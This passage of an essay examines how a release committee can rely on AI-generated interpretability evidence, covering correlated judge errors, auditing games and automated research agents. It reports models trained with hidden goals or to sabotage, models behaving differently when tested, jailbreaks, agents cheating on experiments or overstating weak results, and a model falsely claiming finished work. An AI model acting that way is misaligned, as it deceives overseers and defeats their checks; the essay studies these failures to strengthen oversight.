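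Nine judges then marked the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, again without an answer key. The more a model resembled a judge, the higher the judge marked it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models would resemble good judges anyway, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. It did so even though the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

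These models are now old, but the newest evidence points the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs with trusted verdicts. These judges come from three companies, and each was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges each err on 8% of pairs and their errors have that correlation, then when one errs, the chance that the other does too is

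0.08 + 0.56 × (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.60

instead of 0.08 if they were independent. So the 60% in the invented case is a realistic figure for strong models, at least on this task.

Adding more judges helps less than one would expect. A common estimate of how many independent votes a panel is worth is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation of their errors. For the three judges above, this gives 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families of models on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority verdict of 100 people as the right answer. The panel was worth about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The whole panel was right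 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model (84.3% and 90.5%), although at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

None of these studies tested checkers of feature labels, and the comparison is imperfect because a scorer has to predict a feature's real activity, not just judge its label. If the explainer and the scorer both wrongly conclude that a feature responds to sarcasm, the feature's measured activity can still reveal the error.

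Mistakes shared by the explainer and the checker can get through when the measurements don't cover them. The test passages may leave out the cases that would expose the error, as with "don't stop" and the bus stop. Or the two models may interpret a vague phrase the same way, so the label scores well even though a person would read it differently. Sometimes nothing is measured, and one model simply reads another's explanation and grades it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, call the whole arrangement a self-referential loop and point out that several explainers may agree on a label because they have the same biases.

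*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes an even simpler way for a score to mislead in fuzzing, the test with marked words. Sometimes a rule that never uses the label, such as checking whether the middle token is marked, can predict the answer. A score is then evidence for the label only if the scorer beats such rules. Scoring the same passages with the wrong label helps check whether the scorer uses the label. In one test on natural text, a scorer got 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it was using the labels. The language models in the stored tests also rarely followed the middle-token rule when it gave the wrong answer, but there were only 16 such cases for each scorer.

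### Whether models favour their own work

If the same model writes and checks the labels, it may also prefer them because they are its own. Several early studies reported that language models prefer their own writing, but later studies have estimated a weaker preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four of these studies. They suspected that judges vote for their own bad answers partly because those answers come from questions the judges find hard, where they would misjudge any model's answer. So they replaced the judge's own bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and asked again. On average, the difficulty of the questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, but some models still had a real bias. On one test of general helpfulness, Gemma-2-9B gave its own worse answers a 43.5% chance of being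 better, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained after the correction.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models preferred their own descriptions over other models' by only 1.9 percentage points more than expected, which could be chance, though the design could have missed a preference of up to about 4 points. But all five strongly preferred text written by models. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones 77–95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time.

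If the company uses a different model as the checker, it avoids any preference the explainer has for its own work, but that preference seems to be small. The preferences and mistakes that models share are larger, and a different model will probably have them too.

### Checking with a different model

In Delisle and Tan's labelling test, an example of cross-checking, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B each labelled the same features and tested the other's labels. The result depended a lot on which model did which job. For GPT-2's most important features, the average AUROC was 0.47 when Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral tested them, and 0.67 when they swapped roles. These numbers don't show whether Mistral wrote better labels or Qwen was the better tester. Neither model tested its own labels, so the study also can't show how much cross-checking helped.

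Swapping the explainer and checker was more useful for comparisons. Delisle and Tan tested whether removing the dominant direction before training the sparse autoencoder gives better labels for the important features. The change raised the average score in six of the eight models and lowered it in two. For every model, the score moved the same way under both pairings, though some of the differences were too small to be certain. A conclusion that holds after the swap is less likely to come from a quirk of one explainer or checker, but both could still make the same mistake.

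The choice of test passages also mattered. For random features in Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell from 0.82 to 0.68 when the inactive passages were ones that activated a similar feature. A company that can make only one improvement might do better to use harder passages than to add a second model, because the correct answer for each passage is known from measurement.

Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small, openly available ones. Combining six leading models with five small ones raised the panel's effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were much less accurate, and the combined panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes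 they share. At the company, Ines could write 100 wrong labels of the kinds she has seen the explainer produce, mix them with good ones, and count how many the checker lets through. The result would give her an estimate to replace the invented 60%.

### Experiments and direct checks

Tomas's experiments avoid the problem of shared opinions, because whether the false reports stop doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the labels. But if he uses the agent's prompts and its way of counting false reports, he will reproduce any flaw in them.

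Suppressing the features that Delisle and Tan studied had large effects, but much of the damage came from upsetting a balance between features rather than from removing anything meaningful. In one test, the researchers altered five of the top 50 features to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed, but not when another noun did. This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. When they used a ranking that left out the misleading features, it worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively. Before relying on the twelve, the company could train a second dictionary from a different random start and check whether the agent arrives at matching features.

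An experiment also doesn't show that a label is correct. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that one general label can fit a group of similar features. Detection can't reveal this because it tests only whether the label fits the feature, not whether it fits that feature better than it fits similar features. Testing the effect of turning the feature up is better, but the same label may correctly predict the effects of several related features. Language models often grade these tests as well. Boggust and colleagues, for example, turned each feature up and then switched it off, and had GPT-4o mini judge which of the resulting texts fitted the label.

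A person can examine twelve features directly. Suppose Ines examines each one carefully and catches 90% of the wrong labels. One label in 100 would remain wrong, and the chance that all twelve are right would rise from 0.28 to 0.89. A random sample of 300 labels with no errors gives the same figure, but only if the twelve are typical, and it takes 25 times as many checks. The random sample is still useful because the agent may have overlooked a thirteenth feature whose label was wrong, and the error rate in the whole dictionary gives some indication of how likely that is.

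If Ines reads the label first, she will tend to see what it describes, which makes her judgment less independent. *DECODE* has people look for the pattern in the passages first and then compare it with labels from three different explainers. The system was designed for reviewing a whole dictionary, whereas researchers usually inspect only about a hundred features by hand, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues. Their program picks out features for a person to judge, such as typical ones and ones on which its own predictions disagree. It learns from these judgments and sorts the remaining features into five groups, including well explained, missing the context, and noisy. Three experts used it on 16,384 features. This is a sensible way to use limited human attention, but the program's classification of a feature that nobody looked at is another prediction, so the twelve should be among the features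 that people judge themselves.

### Reliable answers and new questions

Suppose every label is right, another dictionary gives matching features, and Tomas's experiments work each time. The chair still wouldn't know what the model does when a customer asks to see the work, because even correct labels leave out how the features act together.

A chain is reliable if it usually gives correct answers to a certain kind of question, even if nobody in it knows why they are correct. So its record isn't enough to tell whether a new question is similar enough to the old ones. Someone who understood the mechanism could at least judge that, and say which old results should carry over.

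The reader can also introduce errors. In Boggust and colleagues' study, people with accurate labels still sometimes misjudged which phrases would activate a feature. If the chair misreads one label in twenty, she has only a 54% chance of reading all twelve correctly, even when every label is accurate.

Understanding can also make a chain more reliable. A company that saw low scores for GPT-2's most important features would have known that something was wrong. It might have responded with a better explainer or another checker, but neither would have removed the cause. Delisle and Tan had worked out why the misleading features ranked highest, so they could correct the ranking without retraining the dictionary.

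## Whether a safety judgment can rest on shared understanding

The chair of the release committee can't wait until somebody fully understands the model. She has to release it, hold it back or restrict who may use it, and her decision affects customers. When Wang and colleagues published the indirect-object circuit, they could list what they didn't understand and leave it for others to work out. If the chair signs a release with a similar list attached, customers will start using the model while those questions are still open.

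### What a safety judgment needs

How safe a system must be depends on its use. The same evidence about false reports might justify letting fifty of the company's own staff try the model for a month, since they can check its work, but not selling it to an accountancy firm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties safety to use, defining a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to the most capable AI models, arguing that their developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

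Suppose the company writes a safety case for its office model. The main claim might be that the model is safe enough for small businesses that keep their own records. Several narrower claims would support it: that the false reports depend on the twelve features, that suppressing the twelve stops them, that the suppression will keep working in ordinary use, and that someone will notice if it doesn't. Tomas's experiments support the second claim, but nobody has evidence that the suppression will last. Setting out the claims shows the committee which ones lack evidence, though it doesn't improve anyone's understanding of the model.

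Someone also has to answer for the decision to release a model. Other researchers correct a published circuit if it turns out to be wrong. But if the model tells a customer that it has filed a tax return when it hasn't, the customer needs a person who can explain why the company released it and who has the power to withdraw it. The agent can't fill that role because nobody can fine or dismiss it.

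Whoever is responsible for a safety decision needs reasons that other people can question. If the only reason given is that an agent found something, critics can question only the agent's record. If researchers suppress the relevant features in 400 conversations and share all 400, critics can also ask how they chose the conversations and what happened in the unusual ones.

The hardest requirement is to have some reason to expect that the results will hold in situations nobody has tried. The committee needs this because customers can type anything into a released model.

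### Whether safety requires understanding the insides

Some people think nobody can have such a reason without looking inside the model. The best-known argument comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argues that a model's behaviour is poor evidence of whether it would deceive its developers, because a deceptive model would try to look honest. He compares relying on behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. You might learn something from how they answer, but you wouldn't rely on it. He makes a similar point about jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, so they never know how many are left. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all of them systematically.

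Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would probably find many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat it with more training and scan it again. He would bet strongly that interpretability will reach this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal is for it to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Current methods fall well short of this. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the researchers had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

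The MRI comparison supports something weaker than understanding. A doctor can read a scan well without knowing how the scanner works, because doctors have compared thousands of scans with what surgeons later found. A scan for models would need a similar record, built from test results. If that record were good enough, the committee could rely on the scan even if nobody could trace how the model produces a false report. Amodei's argument is therefore strongest as a case for collecting evidence from inside the model, whether or not that evidence leads to an explanation.

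Barez and colleagues share his doubts about behavioural evidence. They say that standard safety measures, such as training on human feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), are not robust to sophisticated failures like a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. But they also think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can handle these failures, and they list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of interpretability.

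The opposite view is that tested reliability is enough for a safety judgment. Doctors had good reason to prescribe aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they had seen its effects on a great many people. This view has an advantage for the committee, since a count of false reports doesn't depend on the feature labels.

OpenAI's published practice comes fairly close to this view. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes asking for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and surrounding the model with several layers of protection, so that others limit the harm if one fails. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. As more people get access, it relies more on the model's alignment and on controls around it. OpenAI also wants its ability to understand models to stay ahead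 of their capabilities, but sandboxes and monitors can work without anyone understanding the model's mechanisms.

Tests have two limits. If the company's model does 3,000 trial jobs without a false report, the committee can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 false reports in a million jobs. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, but some language models, unlike aspirin, act differently because they are in a trial.

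Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that models are already good at telling when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently when they can tell. He thinks interpretability might show whether a model is thinking about being tested, or even stop it from thinking about it.

Nanda once hoped that researchers might come to understand everything important in a model. He now thinks they can't realistically understand enough to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, because the unexplained part will always be large enough to contain the deception. He doesn't expect any other method to provide that guarantee either, and compares such a guarantee to promising that a particular person will never betray you. He recommends using several methods that each add some confidence.

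Probes, one of Nanda's favourite methods, explain very little. A probe is a simple statistical test trained to detect whether a given idea is present in a model's activations. His team used probes on jailbreaks, such as disguised requests for help with cybercrime. The models often complied, but their activations still represented the request as harmful, so a probe could catch it. When the interviewer mentioned a detection rate of 99.9%, Nanda said that people would be more impressed than they should be. Attackers haven't yet had much chance to try to fool the probes.

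He also describes his team's investigation of a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself but turned out to be confused. A similar finding would help the company choose a repair. If its model claims to have finished because it misreads an error message as a success, engineers can fix the message. If it has learned that customers are happier when they hear that a job is done, fixing the message won't help. Both faults could produce the same number of false reports in trials, so the committee couldn't tell from the count which repair to ask for.

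*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the contrast between studying mechanisms and studying behaviour is misleading, because researchers learn what a part does by finding out what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole. It also argues that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. This favours Nanda's view. The claim about the twelve features already depends on counts of false reports, and those counts alone can't show what will happen when conditions change.

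How much the committee needs to understand depends on the type of harm. People can check whether a job is finished, so tests can catch many false reports that it is. The committee would depend far more on evidence from inside the network if the harm came from a hidden aim that affects behavior only in rare circumstances.

### Dividing the understanding among people

If a safety judgment requires some understanding, that understanding may not have to belong to one person. Nobody who approves a new airliner could personally check its wings, engines and software. *Scientific collaboration* (Montuschi, 2025) describes science as increasingly collaborative, partly because its theories and technology have reached a complexity that was unthinkable a few decades ago. Hardwig's 99 physicists were an early example. If we accept divided expertise for aircraft and particle physics, it would be odd to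 insist that one person understand an entire neural network.

But engineers, like the mathematicians who divided up the classification proof, can pass one another exact results. Accident investigators have learned where one team's assumptions tend to clash with another's. The company's researchers have no exact results to exchange, and nobody has a long history of failures to learn from about where such clashes occur.

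The philosophers Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla raise a further problem. In large collaborations, such as those that build climate models or run drug trials in many hospitals, nobody may be able to answer for the result. People in these projects constantly decide how much evidence is enough and which kind of mistake would be worse. Someone who fears missing a real effect will decide differently from someone who fears a false alarm. These decisions depend partly on what each person cares about, and the final result doesn't show them. There may be no author who can vouch for them all.

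The safety report could contain many such decisions. Suppose the agent counted a report as false only when the model had done none of the work, which might have been a reasonable way to get a clean measurement. If Tomas repeated the interventions with the same count, he would find that suppressing the twelve features stops the false reports, even if the model still claimed that half-finished jobs were done. Karim may have seen the rule in the code and thought it sensible for a first study. Each of them would have acted reasonably, but the chair would take "stops the false reports" to include false claims about half-finished jobs.

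Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla propose that a collaboration should have a model of itself that covers its members' interests and values and how these affect the methods. At the company, this could be a few pages recording who set each threshold and why, and who was under pressure to meet the release date. Much of the agent's entry would be blank, because Karim can find the rule the agent used but can learn what it was trying to avoid only from whatever reasoning it wrote down at the time.

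The comparison with aircraft also fails because an engineer inspects a wing, whereas one AI model may inspect another. At Anthropic, existing Claude models help develop new ones, including by writing research code and assessing how well aligned the new models are. The model giving the explanation may be untrustworthy, and even a trustworthy one may share the blind spots of the model it examines. So some of the evidence has to come from other sources, such as measurements or people who read the raw material themselves.

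### Audits with a known answer

Anthropic has several times tested auditors by putting a problem into a model and asking others to find it. In the first test, in 2025, one team trained a model to have a hidden goal, and several other teams, some with a sparse autoencoder and some without, competed to discover it. According to Nanda, most of the teams eventually succeeded, and one with the sparse autoencoder won by a wide margin. Its member in New York had finished before the people on the Pacific coast started work. This is good evidence that a sparse autoencoder can help people find something they didn't know to look for, though it comes from one model and a few teams.

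Human games are hard to repeat because people who know the answer can't play again and auditors differ in skill. Anthropic therefore gave the same challenge to software in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. An investigator agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the goal in 13% of its runs under realistic conditions. It tended to get stuck on its first hypotheses. When another program ran many of these agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Part of that gain must come from having more tries, since five independent attempts at 13% would have an even chance of at least one success. The interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to winning.

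Anthropic built two more agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to read. Anthropic points out that it also used the hidden-goal game to develop the investigator agent, so that agent's result in the game may be inflated, and that planted problems may not resemble natural ones.

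These success rates limit what a clean audit can show. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. An audit that would find it 42% of the time, and never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. The chance that the model has a hidden goal is then

0.10 × 0.58 / (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90) ≈ 0.06

The audit was worth doing, but the committee should be only a little less worried than before.

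A later test was closer to a release decision. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work without trying to hide it, and added two versions without that training. An automated agent tested all five in about 2,100 conversations, scored each conversation and wrote a summary for each model. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to work out which models had been trained to sabotage. He got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the others.

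The agent's summaries and average scores would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but the information didn't reach the summary. All five models also misbehaved in many smaller ways, which hid the serious cases in the averages. For example, if 10 conversations out of 2,000 score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.04. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

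Treutlein and colleagues stress that these were easy cases, because the saboteurs made no effort to avoid detection. They also note that the agent would have caught all three on its own if the comparison had been with Anthropic's released model, which misbehaved much less. The result is still awkward for the company in the invented case, whose committee gets nearly everything it knows about the twelve features from one machine-written summary. Karim could read the agent's strangest experiments, as Bowman did, whether or not the write-up mentions them.

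### Agents that do the research

Software is already better at doing some safety research than at judging the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt.

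Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. The score for one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is low if a method neglects any one of them. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.4. If it makes no progress on the third, the geometric mean is zero.

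For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains mostly persisted in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven problems with human ideas, the best agent method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't call this a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 noisy attempts.

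The precautions in this study would suit the company too. Before each experiment, the agent had to write a short paper explaining the method, which it couldn't change after seeing the result. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed. The researchers excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which they found cheating. For example, some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others hid their use of forbidden data. However, the monitor used the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed what they tend to miss.

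The short papers let a person understand what the agents did to a model, but not what happened inside it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner didn't need to know what happened inside because they could use benchmarks to tell whether a method worked. They chose the task partly for this reason, and cite an argument that automated research is more dangerous where people have to judge the results and may judge them badly. The release committee has to judge the results itself because no benchmark measures whether a model is safe enough to sell.

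Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on this less tidy kind of work. They gave an agent, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, the main questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit to answer each one. The researchers who wrote those papers then scored the agent's papers as if reviewing for a conference. The agent did all the engineering without help, but its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

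The agent made mistakes that would worry a safety committee. It rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented these weak negative results as real findings. It sent its drafts to AI reviewers, which noticed many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but it mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half its credit unspent. An agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all of these mistakes on one of the two questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the people marking them knew that a machine had written them. But deciding when a question has been answered well enough is a large part of a safety judgment, and the agents did it poorly.

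If the company's agent reported that it had looked for a thirteenth feature and found none, the committee should ask how thorough the search was, since the agent could have reported the same thing after trying a few dozen prompts.

### What developers put on record

In September 2026, after a series of security incidents, OpenAI called for companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI says this is because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. An aircraft maker can reuse much of the argument for its last aircraft, but an AI developer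 may not be able to.

*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes OpenAI's guidelines, which cover training but not release. They recommend that agents clean up the training data and that people also review it. The guidelines also ask developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set a level at which they will stop. Developers should store transcripts of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and a live monitor should be able to pause a run and alert a person on call. Most of these measures help people reconstruct what happened and who had to act. Someone like Karim could do his job much better with a record that neither the agent nor a hurried colleague could have edited.

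By November, OpenAI was using safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because the model needed more time to meet its standards. Named bodies can therefore answer for a decision, but that doesn't settle whether their members, or anyone who reports to them, can explain why a model behaves as it does.

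Developers usually publish a new model with a system card, which describes the tests they ran. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4 used the investigator agent, which has interpretability tools, as well as the agent that holds conversations. The findings that Anthropic highlights from the Claude 4 system card came from the conversations. Anthropic later cited its audits of several Claude models as evidence that the models were unlikely to sabotage the company. The January 2026 test of that auditing method relied on transcripts of behaviour. In these cases, interpretability helped investigators find things, but the argument for safety didn't depend on anyone's explanation of a mechanism.

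### An explanation that exposes the mistake

The company's safety report depends on such an explanation, so the committee needs a way to judge it. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes that a good explanation enables an expert to identify when something is wrong. He imagines a family doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis and asks for its reasons. The system answers that it linked the patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, which is common in that age group. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a small group in which the usual pattern doesn't hold, so she can see the mistake. For Barez, an explanation that leads people to trust a wrong answer has failed, however satisfied they are with it.

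In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight. The system diagnoses a lung infection, and the explanation shows that it gave the flight almost no weight. Barez suggests that the system overlooked jet lag. Many doctors would think first of a blood clot in the lung, which is far more dangerous and is made more likely by long flights. But the example supports his criterion, because a doctor who sees from the explanation that the system neglected the flight can use what she knows about flights to reach a diagnosis that neither the system nor the person who wrote the explanation had considered.

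The criterion is attractive for a committee because the doctor doesn't need to understand neural networks. But she does need an explanation in terms she knows how to judge. The chair can't judge a list of twelve labelled features, because she has no independent idea of which features ought to matter. "The model reports success when a file saves, without checking what is in the file" would be much better, because someone who has run an office could ask what the model does when a person saves an empty file from a template, as people often do.

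Barez describes a research agenda, not a finished system, so his criterion hasn't been tested much. The company could test it in an afternoon, using the idea behind Anthropic's games. Someone outside the team would prepare several versions of the safety report, some with a planted error, such as two features swapped or an experiment with its result reversed. The four researchers and the committee would then look for the errors. If nobody noticed that an explanation was wrong, the correct one can't have added much to their understanding.

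### What the committee has to find out

The chair doesn't need to understand how the twelve features produce a false report, as long as she can put certain questions to people who can answer them, show her the evidence and handle a follow-up they hadn't prepared for. They can use software to run an experiment they chose themselves, but if they can only pass on the agent's reply, she might as well ask the agent herself.

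| Question | Who should answer | What they should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model still claim to have finished when the customer asks to see the work? | Tomas, with someone who does this kind of office work | Conversations, alongside the files that the model did or didn't produce |
| Do other features take over if engineers suppress the twelve for good? | Tomas and Ruth together | Results from long runs, including conversations that the dictionary rebuilds badly |
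| What counted as a false report? | Karim | The rule in the agent's code, and cases that only just fell on either side |
| What did the agent's write-up leave out? | Karim | The failed experiments and the most surprising results |
| Could the team tell if the explanation were wrong? | Ines | How many planted errors her colleagues found |
| Who will notice a failure after release, and what would make the company withdraw the model? | The chair | A named person, and a limit fixed in advance |

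Behavioural tests can answer the first question, at least for the requests the testers think of. It is harder to tell whether other features will take over. Long runs can show that none has so far, but people would need some understanding of how the twelve work together to have a reason to expect that none will. The agent's account might help, if Tomas and Ruth can use it to make correct new predictions.

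Someone also has to be responsible for how the parts fit together. Engineering projects have a chief engineer for this, who doesn't know every part in detail but has to explain what happens when two teams' results conflict. The chair can't do this because she couldn't tell a serious conflict from a trivial one. Ruth might be a sensible choice, since her measurements bear on everybody else's work. She would need time to review the other three's evidence, and the authority to delay the release if she found that Tomas and the agent had counted false reports in a way that Ines would never have accepted.

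If nobody can say whether other features would take over, the chair could still approve a limited release that doesn't depend on the answer. An ordinary program, short enough for one person to understand completely, could check that the file exists and isn't empty before the customer sees a message that the job is done. It wouldn't catch a file full of wrong figures, so the first customers should be ones who check figures anyway. The statement the chair signs would then rest on the trials, the program and the person watching for failures. It would mention the engineers' suppression of the twelve features only as an extra precaution.
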